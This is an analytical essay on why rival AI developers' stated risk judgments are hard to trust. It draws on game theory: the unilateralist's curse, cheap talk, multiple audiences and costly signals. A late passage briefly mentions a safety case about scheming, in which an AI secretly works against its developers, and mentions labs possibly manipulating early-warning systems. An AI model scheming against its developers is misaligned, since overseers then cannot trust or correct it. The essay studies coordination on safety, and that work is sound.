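# Hidden and strategically reported risk judgments among competing AI companies

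## Why restraint depends on knowing what other developers believe

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each company decides largely for itself whether its next system is safe enough to train and to release. That decision depends partly on the company's risk judgment, which is what it believes, as distinct from what it says, about how likely its work is to cause a catastrophe. Rivals cannot observe that belief and have to infer it from the company's statements, published documents and conduct.

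Developers have reason to care what their competitors believe about risk, because a catastrophe would harm people outside the company that caused it. Suppose five developers could each take some dangerous step. If four hold back and the fifth goes ahead, the world still runs the risk. So the decision falls to whichever developer thinks the step is least dangerous, and that developer is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. As a result, when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, someone takes it too often, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

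### The curse in numbers

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of the problem. In the model, any one of N actors can carry out an initiative alone. The initiative's true value to everyone together, V, is positive if it makes the world better off and negative if it makes the world worse off. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

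Let V be negative, so that nobody ought to proceed. An actor abstains as long as the error is no larger than −V, since a larger one would lift the estimate above zero. Write F(−V) for the probability of that. All N actors abstain with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that at least one of them wrongly proceeds is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor makes the mistake about 16% of the time. Each actor's chance of making it stays the same as more actors are added, but the chance that at least one does rises to 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

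In the model, a harmful action can go ahead even when every actor wants what is best for all and is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. As the group grows, the average estimate tends towards the truth, but the highest estimate tends away from it, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Auctions have the same structure. The winning bidder is often the one who overrated the goods, which economists call the winner's curse. The clearest historical case that Bostrom and colleagues offer is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there but had not. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

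A made-up example shows how V relates to a risk judgment. Suppose all developers agree that a step is worth +1 to the world if it goes well and −99 if it ends in catastrophe. Its expected value is 1 − 100q, where q is the probability of catastrophe. A developer who puts q at 3% gets −2 and stops, while one who puts it at 0.5% gets +0.5 and proceeds. They disagree only about q, which both think is small and nobody can measure directly.

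That is also why the curse may matter more here than elsewhere. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) points out that in most of life, institutions already limit its effects. A chemist can pass along a drug candidate with possible side effects because later trials exist to catch them, and countries negotiating over pollution share their estimates as they bargain. The paper lists three areas without such protection: rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI belonged to all three. Data on extreme risks are scarce, so people rely on models, and different models give very different answers. In the formula, this means a larger standard deviation of errors. Doubling it while leaving V at −1 raises the chance of a mistake to 31% for one actor and 84% for five.

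Pooling, which means combining several actors' separate estimates into one on which all can act, removes most of the problem. Suppose five developers arrive at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The mean is −0.94, so the group should abstain. Left to their own estimates, four abstain and the fifth proceeds in good faith. Over many repetitions with V at −1, five actors who follow their average would go wrong about 1% of the time instead of 58%. What the fifth developer lacks is four numbers and a reason to believe them. (Even the average has limits. Developers who read the same research and hire one another's staff probably share some errors, and averaging does nothing about a shared error.)

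### What each remedy requires an actor to know

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They say actors can do this by deliberating together, adjusting their own estimates, or deferring to the group in action while keeping their own opinions.

Deliberation means sharing data and reasoning until the disagreement shrinks. An actor must know who the others are, see their evidence and trust it. The three researchers doubted that this would always work. Communication takes time and effort, people often still disagree after a full briefing, and disclosure is sometimes dangerous in itself. This last problem arose in AI in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, based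 on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted much of it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An honest developer can therefore have good reasons to withhold the same evidence that would lead a rival to share its judgment.

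If the evidence has to stay private, sharing only the conclusions may be enough. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. Each then learns something different and updates. Aumann proved that if their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both know the numbers, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end.

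A card game shows why that condition matters. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, since he has ruled out the 4. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still disagree, because for all Ben knows the card is the 3, in which case Ann would think he might have seen the 4. Now suppose they take turns announcing their estimates. When Ben says 1/3, both know, and know that the other knows, that the card is not the 4. If the card were high, Ann would now drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 as well. They now agree without having shown each other any evidence, but if Ann had falsely said zero, Ben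 would have moved to zero too.

So exchanging estimates without the underlying data can work in principle, if the speakers are honest and have the same priors. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic, and say that whatever makes data hard to share can also make honest estimates hard to turn into common knowledge. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a review of research on disagreement, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson concluded that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. They attributed much ordinary disagreement to people's prior belief that they reason better than others. Company leaders who think their own firm is the most careful in the field would have such a prior, and a rival's alarm would hardly change their risk estimates.

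An actor can also correct for the curse without communicating. Its decision matters only if everyone else abstains, in which case their estimates were probably lower than its own. The actor should therefore work out what the initiative is worth assuming its own estimate is the highest in the group, and act only if that value is still positive. Sensible bidders at auctions do the same when they bid below their own valuation.

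In practice this becomes a threshold. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which V itself comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and in which the errors have the same distribution. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four for one above 1. The developer at +0.3 in the earlier example would stay put even if it had only one rival. Working the rules through for four actors gives these chances that somebody takes the step:

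| Rule that all four actors follow | Harmful step (V = −1) | Beneficial step (V = +1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on any positive estimate of one's own | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Act only on an estimate of one's own above 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| Act only if the average of all four is positive | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The threshold rule does surprisingly well for actors who never communicate, but it requires each actor to know a good deal about the others. An actor must know how many others there are. A developer that counts one rival when it has three will set its threshold at 0.54 when it should be 1. It must also know what the others believed beforehand, how large their errors tend to be and whether those errors are independent. Finally, it must know that the others use the rule too. If only one of four actors adopts the threshold while the other three still act on any positive estimate, the chance of a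 mistake falls only from 50% to 42%. In an endnote to their working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real actors will probably have different priors, have overlapping information and be unsure how many others there are. They say the equation can account for this, but that the model would become far more complex.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if all actors follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Sometimes that strategy involves chance. For example, if each of fifteen actors sees a green or red light that correctly signals whether to proceed 75% of the time, with even odds beforehand and equal stakes either way, an actor who sees green should proceed only about one time in seven. But the proof requires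 that all actors value every outcome identically and have the same chances of seeing any given piece of evidence. Competing companies don't meet the first requirement and very likely don't meet the second.

The remaining remedy is deference, which means acting on the group's judgment instead of one's own. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor need not change its mind or even learn what the others think, as long as an accepted procedure decides. They note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest actor decide for everyone, would cancel the bias. More serious procedures include existing law and a vote. American microbiologists took a similar course in 1974, when they agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. Where only national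 law is available, the curse can reappear among countries, because the one with the most optimistic estimate is then the most likely to permit the step.

Actors who cannot hold a vote can instead follow a norm of proceeding only if they predict that a majority of those able to take the step would approve. This norm needs no communication, but it relies on each actor knowing what the others believe. To hold back, the developer at +0.3 has to realise that most of the others are below zero. If it assumes, as people tend to, that the others see things much as it does, it will predict a majority in favour and go ahead. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the norm still helps somewhat when predictions are poor, provided the optimists realise that they are more optimistic than the others.

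They also ask who belongs in the imagined majority. Some people are unable to act only because they judged the action a bad idea long ago and never developed the means. A poll of those who can act leaves these people out, so it is biased towards action. This bias is plausible in AI, since anyone who thought advanced systems too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running a company that builds them. Arguably, an actor who intends to go ahead whatever the result should not have a vote.

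The principle's proponents address an obvious objection, that dissenters who defied their peers have done the world a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The proponents reply that a bias towards acting alone may once have offset too much obedience, but this does not show that it does so in every field today. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also worried that conformity could help groups that are already powerful, such as a mafia cartel, coordinate against everyone else. A norm that led the largest AI companies to act as one body would deserve the same suspicion.

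### Competitors do not share one goal

The discussion so far covers actors who want the same thing. They have no reason to misreport their estimates, since a false estimate would only lead the group to a decision that the speaker also considers worse. But even these actors struggle to make honest estimates common knowledge.

Companies that compete for customers and investors have interests that can conflict with the common good. An endnote by Bostrom and colleagues lists two ways in which self-interested actors go wrong. They may benefit themselves while harming everyone else, or they may overestimate even their own benefit. An AI developer can do both, because it keeps the revenue from moving first while everybody shares the danger. Rivals' interests do overlap, since no company gains from a catastrophe that destroys it too, so some honest exchange remains possible. But a company that wants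 its rivals to slow down gains by sounding more worried than it is, and one that wants lenient regulators or calm customers gains by sounding less worried. A speaker's reporting bias is the gap between the response it wants and the response the truth would justify. If that bias is large enough, the average of five companies' reports may be far from the average of their beliefs.

Most of what rivals can read about each other comes from the companies themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some also write risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how much danger their models pose.

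Third-party assessors, outside bodies that test models or review a company's safety claims, offer a partial check. One of them, METR, is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Until recently, assessors often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside the company. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering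 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

How much rivals should infer from a company's risk statements is disputed. One view is that these statements are cheap talk, meaning that listeners cannot check them and the speaker faces no direct consequences whether they are true or false. Another is that companies mean what they say and can prove it with a costly signal, an action that a company with a different belief would not find worth imitating. A third view is that hidden beliefs are not the main obstacle to restraint, because developers might understand one another's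 fears and still race to avoid falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) portrayed the leaders of American companies as increasingly agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but unable to risk slowing down alone.

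## The view that AI companies' risk statements are cheap talk

Some critics who call companies' risk statements cheap talk think that companies exaggerate the danger of AI, while others think that they play it down. Both groups believe that a company says whatever gets it the response it wants, so a rival can learn little about its beliefs from what it says. Critics in either group may still think that AI is dangerous. The essay *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, for instance, warns of a race to extinction. It complains that people still treat the companies as good-faith actors, perhaps because AI safety researchers and company staff mix socially.

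### The case that companies overstate the danger

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a recent version of this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. The article begins with cigarette executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by drawing attention to a future catastrophe that could wipe out civilisation. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

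Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He points to an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 that discuss AI's risks without mentioning societal collapse. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. This suggests that alarm was useful to the companies, but it doesn't show that they raised it for that purpose. Kayser-Bril thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret.

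In other versions of the argument, the risk statements are aimed at investors, who may conclude that a product able to end the world must be worth a lot of money, or at legislators, who may be frightened into writing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI and capitalism, traces the argument's popularity to critics on the left and notes that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up variants of it. It names Yann LeCun, long a leading researcher at Meta, among the loudest proponents of the idea that AI executives spread fear to capture regulators.

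### The case that companies understate it

In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter argued for nearly the opposite view. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and if talk of extinction served their interests, their leaders should have promoted it the most. But Musk was the only head of a technology giant who said outright that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

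The essay's best evidence of a motive comes from a private meeting that Cade Metz describes in his book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

Companies that once spoke frankly came under similar pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as they grew. Fear of regulation probably mattered most, according to the essay. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to play down risk, since customers prefer products that sound safe and a written admission of danger could become evidence in a lawsuit. The effect on hiring is less clear, because a frightening project may repel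 some engineers and attract others.

### What a biased speaker can still convey

Whichever camp is right, a listener who knows that a speaker is biased can still learn something from what the speaker says. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

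Suppose that an AI company has learned how serious a risk is. Call this t, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A rival hears the company's message and chooses a level of caution, a, on the same scale. The rival wants its caution to match the risk, so its ideal is a = t. The company's ideal is a = t + b, where b is its reporting bias, and both sides know b. Each loses the square of the distance between the rival's action and its own ideal:

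Rival's payoff = −(a − t)²

Company's payoff = −(a − t − b)²

The overstatement camp assumes that b is positive, and the understatement camp assumes that it is negative. Suppose b is 0.1. If the rival believed every figure it heard, the company would add 0.1 to the truth. If the rival learned to subtract 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and so on without end. The rival therefore cannot rely on any exact figure.

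Vaguer messages do better. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and both sides understand "low" to mean that t is below some boundary x. On hearing "low", the rival chooses the middle of that range, x/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + x)/2. A company whose t lies exactly at the boundary must like the two responses equally, because otherwise companies just to one side of it would switch to the other message. Its ideal, x + b, must therefore be halfway between the two responses:

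x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

When b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. "Low" means a risk between 0 and 0.3, and the rival responds with 0.15. "High" means a risk between 0.3 and 1, and the rival responds with 0.65. A company that has found a risk of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, so it is tempted to exaggerate slightly. But the only exaggeration available would get a response of 0.65, much more than it wants, so it says "low". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give this as the reason imprecise talk can be credible when precise talk is not.

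Three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. When b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero, so the company always says "high" and the rival learns nothing. The table shows the most informative pattern at several levels of bias. The last column shows how much hearing the company's message reduces the rival's average squared error.

| Bias b | Ranges the rival can tell apart | Fall in the rival's error |
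| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0% |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, communication in such a game always takes this form, with the sender revealing only the range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

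These figures are upper limits. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that a "babbling" outcome is also always possible. If the rival ignores every message, the company may as well talk at random, and then the rival is right to ignore it. This can happen even when the company and its rival want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. In their view, people start from a message's ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

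A company's bias determines which of its two messages is more informative. When a company inclined to overstate risk says "low", it narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, while its "high" leaves a range of 0.7. For a company inclined to understate by the same amount, the boundary moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise message. Rivals should therefore pay most attention to claims that a model is safe if the overstatement camp is right, and to alarms if the understatement camp is right. For example, they would learn more from an alarm raised by Huang than from another one raised by Musk.

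The two camps disagree about the sign of b, and a rival may be unsure of it too. That uncertainty can make the company's statements more informative. Suppose the company knows whether b is +0.25 or −0.25, but the rival thinks the two are equally likely. An overstater can then say "high" whenever t is above 0.25, and an understater only when t is above 0.75. The rival's best responses are about 0.69 to "high" and 0.31 to "low", and its error falls by 42%, whereas it would learn nothing if it knew the sign. An overstater that has found little risk is now willing to say "low" because the rival, which might be hearing from an understater, still takes some precautions. But nobody has measured b for a real AI company, and it may be very large between direct competitors.

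### Why "slow down" is weak evidence from a competitor

The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model wants more caution when the risk is greater. A company may instead want its competitor to be as cautious as possible whatever the risk. In that case, as Sobel shows, cheap talk conveys no information, because a sender will choose whichever message gets the most caution, whether it has found a small risk or a large one.

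Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. "The danger is great, slow down" fails this test between competitors. An alarmed company gains if its rival slows, since a catastrophe becomes less likely and the company gets ahead. A company that isn't alarmed also gains, because it still gets ahead. The rival would hear the same words from both, so it has little reason to change its mind.

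Adding "and we will slow down too" to a risk statement may not make it much more credible. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with an example from Aumann, who proved the agreement theorem. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who has convinced the other that she will hunt stag should keep her word, since 9 is better than 8. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would make the same promise, because she gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 otherwise. Aumann concluded that the promise carries no information. The problem is worse because hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is at least 87.5% sure that the other will do the same.

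Farrell and Rabin's closest example to AI is a market dominated by two firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Even a firm that planned to cheat would profit if the other cut its output. In a footnote, they add that the offer becomes self-signalling if retaliation would leave a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

They doubted that talk was as useless as Aumann thought, and experiments support them. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the stag hunt on real players. Those who spoke before choosing did manage to coordinate, though behaviour changed when the order was reversed. Antitrust law also treats talk between competitors about prices as a real threat, as Farrell and Rabin note. A warning from a rival is therefore weak evidence, but probably better than none. (Players in a laboratory also have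 far less to lose than an AI company does.)

A company's request for everyone to slow down, itself included, is closer to self-signalling, because a company that privately thought the danger small would lose time and revenue in a general slowdown. But such a company might still make the request in two cases. If it is in the lead, it may like a slowdown that keeps it there, which is the overstatement camp's complaint about rules that shut out rivals. If it expects governments to refuse, it risks little by asking. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September, "We can't pause," and a company that believed him could call for a pause without expecting one to happen.

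### Speaking to several audiences at once

Rivals usually learn of a company's warnings from public statements, which customers, investors and regulators also hear. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied how a second listener changes what the first can believe. In their model, the truth takes one of two values, and the speaker's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two listeners. Public honesty is possible if, whichever value is true, the speaker's total payoff is at least as high when both listeners believe the truth as when both are deceived.

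In this made-up case, each number is what a company gains or loses when one audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| What the company has found | With a rival | With customers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Low risk | −1 | +3 | +2 |

If the company spoke privately to its rival, it would always claim that the risk was high, and if it spoke privately to customers, it would always claim that the risk was low, so neither audience would believe it. When it speaks publicly, any lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, and here in both rows the company does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

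A second audience can also make a company less honest. Suppose the company would be honest with the rival in private, but admitting a high risk would lower its payoff from customers by 4. The total in the first row is then −1, so a company that has found a serious danger will no longer admit it in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that summit meetings between heads of state would become uninformative in the same way if every word were public.

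The credibility of AI companies' warnings depends heavily on how the other audiences react to alarm. If alarm drives customers away, public warnings become more credible, at least from companies that still make them. If investors take danger as a sign of power, as the overstatement camp believes, then both audiences reward exaggeration. The same statement may even frighten customers and attract investors. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators can each interpret the same public signal differently. She argues that a declaration of ethical commitment shows ethical intent only if companies that make such declarations reliably behave better than those that don't.

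*Lobbying with two audiences* repeats the analysis with certifiable statements, which listeners can check against evidence, and finds that mutual discipline disappears. A speaker may then reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. So a company that has evidence may be more forthcoming in private, even though public statements may be more believable when a company has none.

### Two labs with private alarms

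*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this kind of reasoning directly to AI companies. It models two competing labs, each with a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. The paper starts from the observation that a race makes warnings look manipulative. If one lab shares evidence of imminent danger and its rival suspects that the evidence exaggerates the risk, the two labs won't act together.

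One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. (Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history.) The labs keep their risk threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings do not lead to coordinated safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, predicting that even a real but limited disaster would do little to slow developers unless it changed their payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability.

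*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also finds that selective disclosure can backfire. A lab that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence generally.

A calculation separate from the paper's model shows why a rival would be suspicious. Suppose a dangerous system produces an alarming result in 60% of tests and a harmless one in 10%. A rival who thinks the two are equally likely then sees one alarming result. If the lab ran a single test, the chance that the system is dangerous rises from 50% to 86%. If the lab ran twenty and showed only the worst, the chance rises to just 53%, because a harmless system would produce at least one alarming result in twenty tests 88% of the time. The result is real in both cases, but the rival doesn't know how many tests the lab left out.

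According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself. This is a problem if one lab is far ahead, because the leader would probably be the first to see a new danger, and the labs furthest behind would be the least able to check its claim. Those labs would also gain the most from ignoring the leader's warning if it turned out to be a bluff. The paper also assesses whether labs could manipulate current early-warning systems to their advantage. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers.

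### Does hype explain who gives the warnings?

Critics of the cheap-talk view usually reply that companies differ widely in how much danger they admit, and that some of the strongest warnings come from people with no commercial interest in AI.

The differences between companies are a serious problem for the view that the whole industry uses fear as advertising. They also fit poorly with Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco. He mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube recently argued in court that the evidence that the companies' products are addictive was too weak. But Zuckerberg has mostly dismissed fears of extinction, so Meta was not among the companies warning about future harms while it cast doubt on present ones.

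The differences are much weaker evidence against the claim that each company says what suits it. A start-up raising billions for an unproven technology may gain by sounding momentous, while an established company already watched by regulators gains by sounding calm. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the companies have different values of b. If their statements differ because their interests do, the pattern is what the cheap-talk view predicts.

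Following one speaker over time is a better test. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not yet exist, so he had no product to promote. By September 2024 OpenAI was much closer to profitability, and his essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. The Obsolete Newsletter infers that founders' early statements were close to their real views and that commercial pressure later muted them. A reader replied that Altman's record also fits someone who used fear to win support and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. The newsletter's journalist largely accepted that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015. Under either explanation, his public statements followed his company's interests, so a rival could not learn much from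 the later ones.

Events in 2026 are harder to square with either the view that commercial success makes companies play down danger or the view that they use fear to raise money. The companies' businesses had grown enormously, and by 2024 investors and engineers were already coming without being frightened into it, so both views predict fewer warnings. Yet in September Axios described the companies as begging for someone to slow the race. Their leaders may have wanted rules to protect their position, or asked for a slowdown they did not expect to get. Both explanations are plausible, but sincere alarm explains the change at least as simply.

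Warnings from individual staff are even harder to attribute to hype. In July 2026 two OpenAI employees, Leo Gao and Alex Zhao, spoke out under their own names. Axios reported that Gao compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and called for developers to coordinate on slowing down. Zhao feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks. People who resign to give such warnings also lose their salary. An employee of a leading AI company told The Obsolete Newsletter that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant, and that the concern was usually genuine.

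This is good evidence that some insiders are afraid. It is weaker evidence about their employers' risk judgments, because people who already feared AI may have joined these companies for that reason, and because management may not share their fears. Even if management is afraid, its warning may not convince a rival, because a company that wants its rival to slow down would probably issue the same warning whether or not it was afraid.

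## The view that companies mean what they say and can prove it at a cost

Leaders of AI companies often warn that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe. People who believe these leaders say competition explains why they keep building. A developer can think the danger is grave and still build, because if it stopped alone, its competitors would take the lead and the danger would remain.

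A hypothetical example shows that this position is consistent. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it stays in the race, 12% if it drops out and leaves less careful rivals in front, and 2% if every developer slows down. Its best choice is to keep building as long as the others do, though it would much prefer that everyone slow down. Building therefore doesn't contradict its warnings, but it doesn't confirm them either, because a company that saw almost no danger would also build.

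### What Hassabis and Amodei said in Davos

Two heads of AI companies stated this position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said. He had long hoped that researchers would take the final steps together in an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed at least on minimum standards, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

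Hassabis also shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 20 January, in a session covered in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, while Hassabis expected that to take five to ten. When Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why they couldn't slow down to it, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied, "Well, you could just slow down."

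According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He said that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

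Later accounts have merged the two occasions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with Hassabis's "I think so" and has Amodei concurring: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But according to its source, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis's answer came from a different panel. The quotation attributed to Amodei was a reply to Minton Beddoes, who had suggested that everyone should hope AI takes a little longer. It is also uncertain who said it, because the World Economic Forum's automated transcript attributes it to Hassabis, while Versolexis, another automated transcript, attributes it to Amodei. Amodei had in any case already wished for more time, but that is a weaker statement than a promise to pause if every rival does.

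Transformer concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side would go on even if it knew the other would stop, but Hassabis claimed he would want to stop. Fudenberg and Koh model both possibilities. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends only on the firm that is ahead. A firm that stops while its rival goes on therefore loses ground without making anyone safer.

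Whether the firm would stop if its rival did depends on the yearly risk of disaster and how fast its profits would grow if it continued alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 5% a year. If continuing alone would raise the firm's profits by 20% a year, it continues whatever its rival does. If continuing alone would raise them by only 3% a year, it wants to stop, provided the rival stops too.

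Both firms in the model know the risk, but real companies have to estimate it. At 3% profit growth, a company that estimated the risk at 1% would continue after its rival stopped, while one that estimated it at 5% would stop as promised. Either could tell an audience in Davos that it would stop if the others did. Robert Wright complained in his newsletter, which New Savanna excerpted, that Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon.

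### Why a convincing signal has to be expensive

The standard theory of how to make such a claim believable comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see how long the applicant studied. Studying takes less effort for able people, so a higher wage can make a certain amount of study worthwhile for them but not for less able applicants. Employers can then infer ability from education, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

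The same reasoning shows how much a signal of alarm must cost to be credible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI company wants its rival to slow down. The slowdown would be worth $2 billion to the company commercially and would also remove the risk of a catastrophe that would cost it $100 billion. The company values removing that risk at $100 billion multiplied by the probability it privately assigns to the catastrophe.

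| Believed risk | Commercial gain | Expected loss avoided | Most it would pay to be believed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |

If the rival will slow down only once it is convinced of the higher figure, the signal has to cost between $3 billion and $12 billion. A company that puts the risk at 1% would also send a signal that cost less than that, and even a company that puts it at 10% wouldn't send one that cost more.

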